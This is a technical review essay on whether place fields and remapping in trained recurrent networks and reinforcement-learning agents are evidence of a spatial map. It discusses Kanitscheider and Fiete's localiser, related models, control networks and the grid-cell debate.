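Kanitscheider and Fiete argue that a network able to localise itself in new rooms must represent those rooms somehow, since robots facing the same problem have to build a map to stay localised. To test this, they froze the input and recurrent weights of the network trained on new rooms, then trained only a new linear readout to identify which of 100 rooms the rat was in. The readout was correct nearly 85% of the time late in each trial, compared with 1% by chance. They call this separation of rooms "a simple form of spontaneous map-building".

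One of the NIPS reviewers didn't see why the network must have created a map, and asked whether it would be enough to extract some features that identify each room. For instance, the hidden state might record an unusually long wall to the north. That could be enough to pick out one room among 100 without any information about the rest of its outline.

As a criticism of the readout test, this is right, and information theory gives an idea of how much the test leaves open. Identifying one of 100 equally likely rooms takes $\log_2 100\approx 6.6$ bits, so the test could never demonstrate more than that. For a readout that is wrong 15% of the time, Fano's inequality guarantees at least

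$$\log_2 100 - H(0.15) - 0.15\log_2 99 \approx 6.64-0.61-0.99 \approx 5.0 \text{ bits}$$

where $H(0.15)$ is the uncertainty about whether a given answer is correct. A layout takes far more. Sorting each of the ten corner distances into just eight equally likely sizes would need 3 bits per corner, or 30 bits in all.

The position errors are a better answer to the reviewer than the readout. With 100 known rooms, a label is enough, because the weights can store a layout for each label. The weights store no layout for a new room, so a label alone wouldn't indicate the position of the wall the rat has just touched. To do as well as it did, the network must have carried some information about where that room's walls were.

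How much it carried is less clear. Kanitscheider and Fiete estimated the fractal dimension $D$ of the hidden states, which is roughly the number of independent ways they vary. In one common definition, the number of states within a distance $r$ of a typical state grows in proportion to $r^D$. Doubling the distance therefore multiplies the number of states by four on a flat sheet, where $D=2$, and by about 45 when $D=5.5$. Their estimates were 5.5 for the one-room network, 5.6 for the network with 100 rooms and 8.5 for the network trained on new rooms.

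Two coordinates and the three measures of uncertainty make five quantities, which is close to 5.5, though a matching count doesn't prove that the network stores these quantities. The additional dimensions in the third network might hold information about the shape of the room. They can't hold all of it as independent numbers, because ten corner distances and two coordinates make twelve. Fractal estimates tend to be too low when the true dimension is high and data are limited, so this evidence is only suggestive. It is consistent with Kanitscheider and Fiete's conclusion that the network keeps a small set of summary statistics. A summary of the walls contains more detail than the reviewer's identifying feature and less than a full floor plan.

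They also argue that good localisation in a new room automatically solves SLAM, because mapping is fairly easy once positions are known. If someone marks the network's estimated position every time the rat touches a wall, the outline of the room appears. But then the observer is drawing the map, from what Cheung and colleagues call "map information".

### How much the units resemble place cells

Another reviewer questioned the biological comparison. Place fields in rodents are usually roughly circular, but the fields Kanitscheider and Fiete plotted were not. The reviewer asked to see the fields of every unit in the network instead of a few examples. The difference in shape is a serious objection to using the network as a model of the hippocampus. It matters less for whether the network holds a map, since a network could represent a room with fields of any shape.

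Kanitscheider and Fiete acknowledge that their network leaves out many biological constraints. They see some value in that, because if place fields and remapping appear without those constraints, the demands of the task may produce them. They suggest that adding constraints, such as a ban on negative activity, might produce other hippocampal features, including sparse firing.

The same reviewer didn't find global remapping between different rooms especially surprising. A colleague had a related complaint about the other findings, arguing that a network that must output position regardless of heading, and room identity regardless of position, needs both kinds of signal and so should be expected to have some units without heading tuning and some with little place tuning. Both criticisms are strongest for the network with 100 known rooms, because it was trained to identify the room. The network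 trained on new rooms was not trained to identify them, and it remapped anyway. Its hidden states did have to differ somewhat between rooms, because the same touch has different implications in different rooms, but the task did not require them to differ so much that the patterns looked unrelated.

The reviewer also asked about rate remapping, which Kanitscheider and Fiete had not examined. Their simulation offers few ways to produce it. Physiologists often change the colour of a box, but the simulated walls have only geometry. One could still move the corners of a room a few centimetres at a time, much as experimenters gradually turned a square box into a circle, and see whether the pattern changes gradually or abruptly. *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* describes a later network that showed both rate and global remapping.

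A reviewer also called the claim to have produced "the first neural solution to the SLAM problem" too strong and listed earlier work, including a 2007 LSTM network that turned laser readings into positions. The 2016 text had already cited that network and noted that nobody had shown it to work across different environments. The claim is still in the conference abstract.

### Memorised routes, memorised rooms and a family of rooms

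None of the three networks can have memorised a route, since they only estimate position and did so on paths the rat had never followed. The result therefore does not bear directly on agents that choose their own actions and could form habits.

The network trained on 100 rooms can store all 100 layouts in its weights, so its hidden state only has to indicate which room the rat is in and where. It still had stable fields and remapped. Within the training rooms, then, stable fields and remapping occur together in a network that may never have built a map during an episode.

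The network trained on new rooms can't have memorised the rooms in which Kanitscheider and Fiete tested it. Any information about a room that it used to correct its position had to enter its hidden state during the trial. In that limited sense it built a new map for each room, which is the most important result of the work.

But every test room came from the same family as the training rooms. All had ten corners, whose distances from the centre were drawn from one distribution. One reviewer suspected that, after so many training trials, the network had seen enough variations to do well on nearly any test, and asked how it would perform in completely different environments. A second shared the concern after reading the others' comments, and Kanitscheider and Fiete's reply convinced neither of them. The third reviewer, who called the work important and impressive, also noted that the rooms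 were not very different from one another and doubted that the network could cope with large differences in size.

A rough count suggests that nearly every test room loosely resembled a training room, but that most did not closely resemble any. If the ten corner distances vary independently and each is equally likely to be short, medium or long, there are $3^{10}=59{,}049$ kinds of room, and the 300,000 training rooms would include about five of each. With four sizes instead of three, there are 1,048,576 kinds, and the training rooms would cover only about a quarter of them. Recalling the most similar training room would therefore give the network a crude layout, but it would still have to adjust that layout using the rat's contacts with the walls.

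Kanitscheider and Fiete regard the network's dependence on such expectations as an advantage, because a rat that rarely touches a wall has to fill the gaps with assumptions about what rooms are usually like. They compare the slow training of the weights to evolution and the fast adjustment in a new room to learning within a lifetime. In the probability model of SLAM, these expectations are the term $P(M)$, the probability of each possible map before the robot has sensed anything. Every mapping system needs some form of this term, so its presence doesn't rule out that the network has a map.

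If the prior $P(M)$ is zero for L-shaped rooms, Bayes' rule keeps their probability at zero however many walls the rat touches. A trained network doesn't follow the rule exactly and might do better or worse. Testing it in a long corridor, or in a room three times the usual size, would show whether its error still stops growing after enough contacts. If the error kept growing, the network would have learned to fill in the details of a familiar kind of room, which is more than memorising 100 rooms but less than being able to map an unfamiliar building.

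Even success in such a test would not show that the network had learned which places connect to which, and a navigator needs to know this. These rooms are single open spaces without doors or inner walls, so they offer very little of this kind to learn. The network could locate the rat accurately in all of them without representing that the way from one place to another leads through a third.

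## Other trained recurrent networks that remap

Kanitscheider and Fiete found that their network's units remapped, but they did not work out how the network switched between patterns. Other researchers have since done so in a simpler network, and several other trained networks remap for different reasons. In the tests below, the only unfamiliar rooms given to networks with fixed weights were altered versions of their training rooms. The tests are therefore more useful for understanding how remapping arises than for judging whether a network can map a new place.

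### One track, two contexts

Low and colleagues wanted to explain why entorhinal cells in mice switch between maps of an unchanged track. They proposed that a circuit would do this if it had to follow the animal's position and remember a context at the same time, and they trained a network of 248 recurrent units on that double task. Its hidden state $h_t$ changes by

$$h_{t+1}=\mathrm{ReLU}(A h_t+B u_t+\beta)$$

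where $A$ and $B$ hold the recurrent and input weights, $u_t$ is the input, $\beta$ is a constant offset, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Unlike an LSTM, the network has no gates.

The simulated animal moves back and forth on a circular track. The network receives the starting position, the velocity at each step, and a two-step pulse whenever the context changes, which happens about once every 50 steps. Between pulses, the input doesn't indicate the context, so the network has to keep it in the hidden state. After training, the network output the correct context every time, and its average position error after 300 steps was about 8 degrees, or 2% of the track.

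Many units had different tuning in the two contexts. Across the population, the hidden states formed two rings, one for each context, with neighbouring track positions next to each other on each ring. Part of this result follows from the task, because the hidden states must differ between contexts for the network to report which one it is in. They must also produce the same position output in both contexts, because the track is the same. The weights stayed fixed after training, and the network was never given a second track.

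### What the position readout leaves free

As in Kanitscheider and Fiete's network, units can remap without changing the decoded position, provided that the weighted sums sent to the outputs stay the same. Low and colleagues worked out how much freedom this leaves. Let $W$ be the weights from the hidden units to the two position outputs, which give the cosine and sine of the animal's angle on the track. If $h_p$ is the average hidden state at position $p$ in one context, a second context can use the state $h_p+\xi_p$ for the same position whenever $W\xi_p=0$, because

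$$W(h_p+\xi_p)=Wh_p+W\xi_p=Wh_p$$

The null space of $W$ is the set of vectors that $W$ maps to zero. Two outputs constrain only two of the 248 dimensions, so the null space has 246 dimensions, and the readout allows $\xi_p$ to be different at every position. Not every choice of $\xi_p$ would work in practice, because the recurrent connections also have to sustain each pattern.

A network with two hidden units and one output is enough to show the effect, if the output is the sum of the two units' activities. The network represents position 0.7 as (0.7, 0) in one context and as (0, 0.7) in the other. The active unit becomes silent and the silent one becomes active, but the change in activity, $\xi_p=(-0.7,\,0.7)$, sums to zero, so the output is 0.7 in both contexts.

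The same freedom might help explain why Jeffery's rats kept performing their task after their place cells remapped. This explanation requires the brain regions that receive hippocampal signals to have produced the same output for the old and new patterns, which nobody has shown.

### Two aligned rings

The readout allows many second maps, so the one that training produces is informative. Low and colleagues calculated $\xi_p$ at 50 positions in each of 15 trained networks and compared these vectors with their average, $v$. If $\xi_p$ equalled $v$ everywhere, the second ring would be an exact copy of the first, shifted sideways. The vectors did not match $v$ exactly, and in an example network they varied smoothly with position. But they were much closer to $v$ than when Low and colleagues rotated the rings at random within the null space, so training had produced a simpler arrangement than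 the task required.

Low and colleagues suggest that the rings are aligned because this lets the network switch between them quickly. The context pulse reaches the hidden units through the input weights $B$, which add the same vector wherever the animal is. If the rings are aligned, that vector can move the network from any position on one ring to the matching position on the other in a single step. If they were misaligned, the recurrent connections would have to produce a different correction for each position, which could take longer.

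A perfect shift would not move any unit's field, because it would raise or lower the unit's activity by the same amount all along the track. Low and colleagues report that fields in the network moved about as much as in mice. But their score, one minus the cosine similarity of the two tuning curves, is also affected by a uniform rise in activity. If a unit's activity at four positions goes from (0, 0, 1, 0) to (1, 1, 2, 1), the score is 0.24 although the peak has not moved. The score therefore doesn't show how many fields moved.

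### How the network holds a position and switches maps

To see what keeps the hidden state on a ring, Low and colleagues set the velocity and context inputs to zero and searched for fixed points, which are states that the network's update barely changes. They found 988 in one trained network. About 60% lay on the two rings, and the rest formed a third ring between them.

Near a fixed point, a small disturbance in certain directions is multiplied at every step by a number $\lambda$, called an eigenvalue. After 20 steps, 12% of the disturbance is left if $\lambda=0.9$, and it has grown almost sevenfold if $\lambda=1.1$. If $\lambda=1$, it doesn't change. On the two outer rings, the largest eigenvalue was close to 1, and its direction ran along the ring. The network can therefore hold any position while the animal stands still, and a velocity input can move the state along the ring to a new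 position. This structure is called a ring attractor.

At most of the fixed points between the two rings, the largest eigenvalue was above 1 and its eigenvector pointed from one ring to the other. These points act like a ridge between two valleys. The context pulse pushes the state over the ridge, and the network's own dynamics carry it to the other ring, near the same track position. Wills and colleagues had inferred attractors in the hippocampus from cells that switched together, whereas in the trained network the stable states and the boundary between them can be calculated from the weights.

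### Why alignment is more informative than low correlation

A low correlation between two maps is evidence that the patterns differ, but it gives no information about how the places within each map are arranged. Suppose that the second map is an exact shift of the first by $v$. If $v$ varies across the units 24 times as much as the pattern for a place does, and is unrelated to that pattern, the correlation between the two patterns for the place is

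$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+24}}=0.2$$

Most physiologists would call that strong remapping, even though the distance between any two places is exactly the same in both maps. The correlation would also be low if the second map had scrambled the order of the places, so only comparing how the places are arranged in each map could distinguish the two cases.

Low and colleagues make this comparison with a misalignment score. They centre and rescale each ring, measure how far apart matching positions lie, and scale the result so that 0 is the mismatch after the best possible rotation and 1 is the mismatch after a random one. A rotated copy of a map keeps all its distances but still counts as misaligned, so the mismatch that remains after the best rotation is more relevant for judging whether two maps share a layout.

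The alignment persisted in harder versions of the task. Networks trained with three contexts formed three aligned rings, spaced like the corners of a triangle, and others handled up to ten contexts. When the track became a two-dimensional surface, each ring became a torus (a doughnut shape), and the two tori were again aligned. The evidence from mice is mixed. Low and colleagues re-examined four recording sessions from two mice, with three or four maps each. Of 18 pairs of maps, 13 were more aligned than chance, and the five exceptions all came from one mouse. Older, hand-designed attractor models typically stored unrelated maps, so a network can have several maps that are not aligned.

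Aligned maps need not represent a layout that supports new paths. Places on a circular track have little structure beyond their order, so a policy that had memorised one lap and ran it on both a red and a blue track might well produce two aligned rings. Low and colleagues' network can't have memorised a lap, since it chose no actions and its simulated animal moved in both directions at varying speeds. For an agent that chooses its actions, alignment would be stronger evidence of a map in a building with branching corridors, where a route differs from the layout.

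### A label for each room

Low and colleagues' readout ties the two maps together, because it uses the same weights in both contexts. *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* describes a network without this tie. It has 500 recurrent units that feed 100 output units, and it was trained in six enclosures: a square, a larger square, a circle, a rectangle, a square with a dividing wall and a square with a hole in the middle. The inputs are the animal's velocity and a label that identifies the enclosure. A fixed formula turns the activities $p_i$ of the output units into an estimate of position:

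$$\hat x_t=\frac{\sum_i p_i(t)\,\mu_i}{\sum_i p_i(t)}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the centre of unit $i$, the animal's average position weighted by the unit's activity. If two units with centres 20 cm and 60 cm from the west wall have activities of 3 and 1, the estimate is 30 cm from the wall. A unit that is equally active everywhere has its centre in the middle of the room and pulls every estimate towards the middle, so the formula favours units that fire in one area. The place fields that developed in the output units are therefore partly a product of the decoder.

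The training did not require global remapping. The researchers recalculated the centres for each walk from the animal's true positions, so the network could have kept similar fields in every enclosure or rearranged them without penalty. When the simulated animal went from the square to the square with a wall, with all weights fixed, the output units' fields in the two enclosures were no more alike than those of randomly paired units, and the original fields returned when the animal went back to the square. An experimenter would have reported this as global remapping. Most of the recurrent units with clear tuning were active along the walls. Between enclosures they changed how strongly they fired or fell silent, but kept their preferred places, which an experimenter would have reported as rate remapping.

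The label seems to drive the change. Most connections from the labels to the recurrent units are negative, and the connections for different enclosures are largely uncorrelated, so each label could silence a different set of units. When the researchers left the square's label on while the animal explored the other shapes, the network kept using the square's map, stretched or squeezed to fit. Remapping in this network is therefore a response to the label, not evidence that the network recognised the room from its walls.

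The network does use the walls to work out its position. It starts without information about its position and has no sense of touch, but its errors fell as the animal explored and then stayed stable for 10,000 steps. Velocity alone can reveal position if the size of the room is known. In a room one metre wide, for example, an animal that has just moved 90 cm east must be within 10 cm of the east wall. The width has to come from the weights, so the network has memorised its six rooms. The published reviews of *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* support this reading. One reviewer concluded from the tests with added noise that the network's internal dynamics correct only small disturbances, and that it recovers from larger ones by encountering the boundaries.

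The six maps also appear to be largely separate. Four dimensions capture over 90% of the variation in the recurrent units within any one enclosure, but all six enclosures together need about 20. If the maps were shifted copies of one another, they would need at most nine dimensions, four shared and up to five for the differences between enclosures. Six maps with nothing in common would need 24. This is a rough count, especially as the enclosures have different shapes, but it suggests much less alignment than in Low and colleagues' networks.

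The label has only six settings, so the researchers could not have given the network a properly labelled seventh room. The closest they came was altering familiar rooms. When they doubled the width of the square and kept its label, the fields stretched and some split in two. When they filled in the central hole, nearby fields spread over the new floor. One reviewer saw strong evidence of "map-like generalisation" in these tests. The network can adapt a map it already has, although it had also trained in a complete square under another label.

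### Networks that keep learning in each room

Wang and colleagues trained a network of 1,000 hidden units to fill in the missing parts of incomplete sensory experiences, without giving it a label or any information about movement. Each simulated room has its own set of sensory signals, which vary smoothly across the floor. When the agent moved from one room to another, many units stopped firing, started firing or moved their fields. The original pattern largely came back when the agent returned to the first room.

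The weights changed along the way. Wang and colleagues trained the network further in each room and paused the training only to record. They measured the change in a set of weights $W$ as

$$s=\frac{\lVert W_{\text{old}}-W_{\text{new}}\rVert}{\lVert W_{\text{old}}\rVert}$$

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all the squared weights. On the move to the second room, $s$ was 0.56 for the recurrent connections and 0.17 for the inputs, and on the way back it was 0.43 and 0.14. Wang and colleagues conclude that changes in the recurrent connections drive both the remapping and the return. The larger change makes this plausible, but restoring the old recurrent weights while the agent is in the second room would be a more direct test.

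They also took the agent through 20 rooms in 30 cycles, with ten simulated minutes in each room. Patterns from the second and third cycles correlated at 0.71 for the same room and 0.16 for different rooms, a gap about as large as in the rats that visited eleven rooms. But at the moment of re-entry in the third cycle, the correlation with the room's earlier pattern was only 0.35, so much of the later match probably came from renewed training. By the last cycle, the correlation on entry had risen to 0.92. With enough training, the network could recall a map from sensory signals alone, but by then its weights had been trained in each room 29 times.

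The task makes remapping likely, even though it does not require the network to identify rooms. Each room's sensory signals are unrelated to those of other rooms and return unchanged on the next visit, so the input channels alone would pass a test for remapping and reinstatement. The hidden units do transform these signals, because their fields are far more localised than the inputs.

Wang, Morris and colleagues (2026), in *A simple model of co-emergence of grid and place fields*, trained a related network to predict the next sensory observation. It developed place-like units and units resembling grid cells, entorhinal neurons that fire at many spots arranged in a triangular lattice. The researchers also trained the network in two adjoining rooms and then removed the wall between them. The grid-like units, which had formed a separate lattice in each room, reorganised into a single lattice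 across both, while the place fields stayed where they were. The researchers did not test whether the place-like units remap between unrelated rooms.

This result resembles the finding that rats' place cells did not respond to locked doors, and it fits the suggestion that other cells carry information about connections between places. But the place fields would be expected to stay put anyway, since the sensory signals away from the missing wall hardly changed. Training also continued for tens of thousands of updates after the wall was removed, so the new lattice may reflect slow relearning. It is unknown whether the same network would respond to the opening if its weights were fixed.

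## Control networks: place fields without a map, and navigation without place fields

Place fields and remapping are strong evidence of a map only if networks without a map rarely have them. One way to test this is to examine control networks that cannot hold a map by design, or that navigate well without place fields. Researchers built some of these networks as controls and others as models of the hippocampus, but the models work equally well as controls.

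### Place fields in networks that recognise objects

In *The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, Luo, Mok and Love fed pictures of a virtual laboratory to networks trained to recognise objects in photographs. A camera took 24 pictures, one every 15 degrees, at each of 289 locations on a square grid, for a total of 6,936. The networks processed each picture separately, with no information about movement and no memory of earlier pictures, so they could not track a path or learn which places lead to which.

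Many units nevertheless met neuroscientists' criteria for place cells, head-direction cells or border cells, which fire near walls. Most units mixed several kinds of tuning, often place with direction. Such units also appeared in untrained networks with random weights.

Luo and colleagues then fitted linear decoders to the units' activity at as few as 30% of the locations (about 87). At the remaining locations, the decoders could estimate the camera's position, its heading and its distance from the nearest wall. The decoders did far better than chance even with untrained networks.

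Random weights can be enough because pictures taken from neighbouring spots look alike. If $I(x,\phi_k)$ is the picture taken at position $x$ in direction $\phi_k$, and $f$ is a unit's response to a picture, the unit's rate map is

$$r(x)=\frac{1}{24}\sum_{k=1}^{24} f\big(I(x,\phi_k)\big)$$

A small step changes the pictures only slightly, so $r(x)$ usually changes gradually across the floor. If the unit is also silent below some threshold, it may be active in just one region, which looks like a place field. The pictures already contain information about position, and the network only has to preserve some of it.

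Luo and colleagues tested whether the place-like units mattered by removing the most place-like ones and refitting the decoder. The position error barely rose, even after they removed a large share, and removing the same number of units at random had much the same effect. Removing the units with the largest decoder weights raised the error more, though some information about position remained. They concluded that "spatial" cells may be inevitable in any sufficiently complex network and superfluous to spatial cognition.

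### What the reviewers disputed

eLife published the paper with three reviews. One reviewer found the case convincing but asked why it left out grid cells. The other two thought the conclusion too strong. One pointed out that place cells in rodents persist in the dark, whereas the networks' place fields would disappear without pictures. The other called the result an important null hypothesis but objected that nobody had compared it quantitatively with animal recordings. Only a small minority of the networks' units were tuned to place regardless of heading, the closest match to hippocampal place cells, and the criteria for identifying them seemed looser than those physiologists use.

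The same reviewer did not accept the removal test as evidence about spatial cognition. The reviewer found it unsurprising that position can be decoded from many weakly tuned units, and thought a better test would have a network navigate and then measure how it performs without its place-like units. Luo and colleagues replied that their work was a cautionary tale, not a model of the brain, and that linear decoders are standard practice in neuroscience.

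Most of these objections concern what the networks imply about animals. For artificial agents, the finding that place-like units can arise without a map still holds. The claim that such units are unnecessary is weaker, because the removal test shows that many units carry the same information but not which of them an agent would use to steer.

The paper did not test remapping, although the response to the reviewers lists it among the planned experiments. With fixed weights and no memory, the network always produces the same activity for the same picture, so its place fields would be exactly the same when it returned to an unchanged room, and identical in two rooms that looked the same. How much the fields would change between rooms that look different is unknown.

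This control does not apply to Kanitscheider and Fiete's localiser, which received no pictures. Recurrent networks need controls of their own, and two studies suggest what these might reveal. *Intrinsic dynamics of randomly clustered networks generate place fields and preplay* (Breffle, Germaine and colleagues, 2024) simulated spiking neurons with random, clustered connections on a straight track. The connections stored no map and never changed, yet the neurons had place fields all along the track, qualitatively similar to those of rats in an unfamiliar maze. Since the external inputs peaked only at the ends of the track, the recurrent connections must have helped to produce the fields in the middle. But these inputs varied steadily with position, so the network, unlike Kanitscheider and Fiete's, received its location at every moment.

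Lin, Huang and Richards (2023), in *Temporal encoding in deep reinforcement learning agents*, found a similar problem with time cells, which fire at a particular moment during a delay. Almost every unit in untrained recurrent networks met the criteria for a time cell, so having such units need not mean that a network is keeping time. The matching control for the localiser would be an untrained LSTM run on the same walks. The closest control Kanitscheider and Fiete report is their network trained in a single room, which had no stable fields in new rooms.

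### Remapping in an agent with no memory

Kappel and Cheng (2025), in *Global remapping emerges as the mechanism for renewal of context-dependent behavior*, tested remapping in an agent that could not remember its previous step. Its feedforward network computed the value of moving north, east, south or west from the current picture alone, so the agent could not build a map during an episode.

The agent started each trial at the foot of a T-maze with 238 positions. For the first 200 trials, the light was white and the left arm held a reward. For the next 200, the light was blue and there was no reward, so the agent lost its preference for the left arm. When the white light came back, the agent went left again, although there was still no reward. Psychologists call this return of an extinguished habit "renewal".

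By the end of the first phase, 31% of the units in the third of the four hidden layers were place-like. Another 46% had tuning that changed with the agent's heading, and the remaining 23% were active for only some headings. About a third of the units in the first layer signalled only the colour of the light, but almost none in the second layer did, and none in the third or fourth. In the deeper layers, the same units therefore carried information about both place and context.

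Only about 6% of the units that were place-like under at least one light were place-like under both. Population-vector correlations between white and blue light were widely spread or close to zero, whereas those between the first white phase and the return to white were high. An experimenter with only these recordings would report global remapping and reinstatement.

The agent's task helps to explain both the place fields and the remapping. Reaching the goal earned 20 points, every other step cost one point, and the agent discounted future points by a factor of 0.8 per step. For an agent that takes the shortest path, the value of being $n$ steps from the goal is then

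$$V(n)=25\times0.8^{\,n-1}-5$$

which is 20 points at one step, about 5 at five steps and about −2 at ten. A unit that helps to compute this value could have a field near the goal without signalling position as such. Under blue light there was no reward, so the correct value was about −5 everywhere. The network therefore had to produce different outputs for the two lights. In a second version of the task, the reward under blue light was in the right arm, so the correct moves again depended on the light. Kappel and Cheng did not test two lights with the same reward, which would have shown how much the units remapped when the task gave them no reason to.

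Unlike Kanitscheider and Fiete's network, the agent also kept learning between recordings. Its training during the blue phase used experience replay, which randomly samples all earlier experience, so the network continued to train on images from the white phase. When Kappel and Cheng limited the samples to the last five trials, the agent did not return to its old behaviour, and remapping was weaker and appeared only with the largest colour difference. Much of the white-light map's stability therefore depended on continued training. However, the recordings for blue light and for the return to white both come from around trial 400, so almost the same weights must have supported both maps.

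In two further results, remapping did not match what the agent had learned about its surroundings. When the second light was only slightly blue, the habit still returned under white light, although the population vectors showed no clear sign of separate maps. A few units that differed strongly between the lights were apparently enough to change the behaviour. In the final phase, the agent gradually learned that the reward no longer appeared under white light either. In the layers nearest the output, the correlations between the earliest and latest white-light patterns then clustered around zero, even though the maze and light were the same as at the start and only the value of going left had changed. In the layers nearer the input, the patterns stayed similar.

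### Place fields from a record of recent inputs

A network's memory may hold only its recent observations. Lin, Yiu and Leibold (2025) gave an agent this kind of memory in *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator*. The agent had a first-person view of a maze of 19 by 19 tiles and had to reach an invisible reward from random starting places. The walls all looked alike, so the view alone was often not enough to determine the agent's location.

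A fixed visual network and a trained layer reduced each picture to 16 features, each active only about 2.5% of the time. Each feature fed a chain of 71 units called a shift register, in which activity moves along by one unit per step and drops off at the end. An active feature switches on the first eight units of its chain. If $u_t$ is the feature's activity at step $t$, the activity of unit $i$ is

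$$x_t^{(i)}=\sum_{j=\max(0,\,i-8)}^{i-1}u_{t-1-j}$$

Unit 40, for example, adds up the feature's activity from 33 to 40 steps ago. Training left these chains unchanged and altered only the layer that produces the features and the layers that turn the register's contents into actions.

Units in the register still developed place fields. Suppose a feature responds to one corner of the maze and the agent always takes the same path from there to the goal. The agent will be in roughly the same spot 33 to 40 steps after the feature responds, so unit 40 will have a field there. If the agent started taking a different path from the corner, the field would move or blur. Lin, Yiu and Leibold likewise note that units late in a chain carry information about place only if the agent keeps to consistent paths. Their trained agent did, usually reaching the goal through the lower right corner. Units late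 in the chains had broader fields than those near the start.

Such a field would pass a split-half test but might well fail if an experimenter sorted the visits by route. The register contains no information about which places connect, except what the order of recent views implies, but the trained layers that read it could still have stored something about the maze in their weights.

When the experimenters moved the reward to the lower left corner and retrained the agent, the place fields shifted, although the walls had not changed. This remapping followed the goal and the agent's new paths.

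The amount of training the agent needs to adapt is better evidence of whether it has a map than its place fields are. The agent needed about 350 million frames to perform robustly in the first maze, then about 50 million to adapt to a new reward location, about the same when new walls blocked its paths, and about 150 million for a new maze. Lin, Yiu and Leibold take this faster learning as a sign that the agent had formed a generalisable representation of the maze and the task. But an episode lasts at most 7,200 frames, so 50 million frames is at least 6,900 episodes. An agent that could plan with a map might need only a few episodes to find a hidden reward in a new place, and could detour around a new wall in the same episode it first met it.

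The agent's faster adaptation in the new maze also can't come from knowledge of the old layout. It probably reflects general skills, such as recognising useful views. The agent adapted even faster in the original maze, so it may have known something about that layout, but any such knowledge did not let it replan at once.

### Do the place-like units affect behaviour?

Lin, Yiu and Leibold also ran a version of the test that the eLife reviewer had wanted. They shuffled the outgoing weights of 32 of the 128 units in the first layer after the register. When they chose the 32 units that carried the least spatial information, performance did not suffer, and the agent always reached the goal, taking 1,065 frames on average. When they chose the 32 that carried the most, the average rose to 2,794 frames and the success rate fell by 4.9%.

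The agent therefore relied on something in those units, which counts against any general claim that spatially tuned units are superfluous. It is less certain that the agent relied on their spatial tuning. Lin, Yiu and Leibold measured spatial information per time step, which is the usual score in bits per spike multiplied by the unit's average activity. Doubling a unit's activity everywhere therefore doubles its score without changing the shape of its field. The top units may have scored highest partly because they were very active, and shuffling the weights of such active units could do damage whatever their tuning. Comparing them with equally active units that had little spatial tuning would settle this.

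### An LSTM that found the goal without place fields

Lin, Yiu and Leibold replaced the shift register with other kinds of recurrent memory, including an LSTM with a similar number of trained weights. They also compared the sparse features with dense ones, made by removing the threshold that kept most features silent. The success rates were as follows:

| Memory | Sparse input | Dense input |
|---|---|---|
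| Shift register | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| LSTM | 0.56 | 0.93 |
| Fixed random recurrent network | 0.51 | 0.78 |

The LSTM agent with dense input was the most successful, and its hidden units had no localised place fields but were active across scattered parts of the maze. In the shift-register agent, population vectors became less similar with distance in much the same way in every direction. Most layers of the LSTM agent showed no strong relation between similarity and distance, and in its output units the relation depended heavily on direction.

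The agent with the stronger place fields was the worse navigator. But the LSTM's better navigation doesn't mean it had a map that the recordings missed. Its paths converged less than the other agent's, and Lin, Yiu and Leibold suggest that its strategy was closer to visual search, helped by the richer input. They report tests with new goals, blocked paths and new mazes only for the shift-register agent, so the LSTM may have learned even less about the layout.

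### Tuning that comes from the modeller's choices

The shift-register agent had place fields partly because its designers chose sparse features and long chains. Researchers have had a long dispute over whether grid-like units in trained networks also depend on design choices. Several groups had reported that these units emerge when a network learns path integration. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks on this task to find out how often that happens. Fiete is also a co-author of the localiser study.

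Most of the networks learned to track position to within 10 cm in an arena 2.2 m wide, but few had even one unit that passed a lenient test for grid tuning. Whether grid-like units appeared depended on the outputs the programmer trained the network to produce. They did not appear when the target was a pair of coordinates or a set of simple bumps of activity, but could when each bump had a ring of inhibition around it. The width of the bump then set the spacing of the grid. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that such results reflect the programmer's choices more than they reflect path integration.

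Sorscher, Mel and colleagues argue in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* that networks trained on path integration develop hexagonal grid cells if their activity cannot be negative. They also replied to critics that their theory already accounted for the failures and that simple bumps can produce lattices under the right settings. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) responded in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* that the new code behind this claim used a different architecture and randomly silenced half of the relevant units during training. With less silencing, the lattices vanished, but the networks still tracked position well.

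Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question?*, do not consider the need for finely tuned settings a fatal problem, since the brain could use those settings. They are more concerned that physiologists have not observed place cells with the inhibitory ring. They think path integration helps explain grid cells, but only together with other requirements, such as an accurate code for position and limits on neural activity.

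When a trained network develops place cells, researchers should check whether its training target or architecture already favoured them. The target for Kanitscheider and Fiete's localiser did not, because it was a pair of coordinates with no place-like units. But the network trained in six labelled enclosures had a decoder that favoured localised fields.

### False positives and false negatives

The object-recognition networks have place fields without any map, so place fields alone don't show that a network has one. Kappel and Cheng's agent shows both remapping and reinstatement without building a map during the episode, so even together these aren't proof that an agent has built one. In both cases, each image contained information about the place or the context. Kanitscheider and Fiete's localiser had no such information in new rooms, and its weights were fixed, so these controls don't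 explain its remapping. But they do make place fields, remapping and reinstatement much weaker evidence of a map in an agent with a camera.

The visual layers of such an agent could serve as a control. If the units that feed the recurrent network already have place fields and remap, the same behaviour in the hidden state adds little evidence of a map. To address the reviewer's objection about darkness, an experimenter could also blank the camera for part of a walk and see whether the fields persist. Persistence would rule out tuning driven only by the current view, but not tuning driven by a record of recent inputs, as in the shift register. The walks would therefore also need to reach each spot by different routes.

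False negatives are possible because a network can spread a map over its units in many ways. Suppose that one unit has activity 1 at the door and 0 at the window, and another has the reverse. A second network could replace them with their sum and their difference, each divided by $\sqrt2$:

| | Door | Window |
|---|---|---|
| Original units | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Sum and difference | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, −0.71) |

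In the second network, both units respond equally strongly at both places, so neither has a field at just one of them. The distance between the two patterns is still $\sqrt2$, and a linear readout can recover the original activities exactly. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that even when a task requires a particular low-dimensional representation, it can be projected onto a large number of neurons in many ways. Their thousands of accurate path integrators without grid cells illustrate this for position, although tracking position in an empty arena does not require a map.

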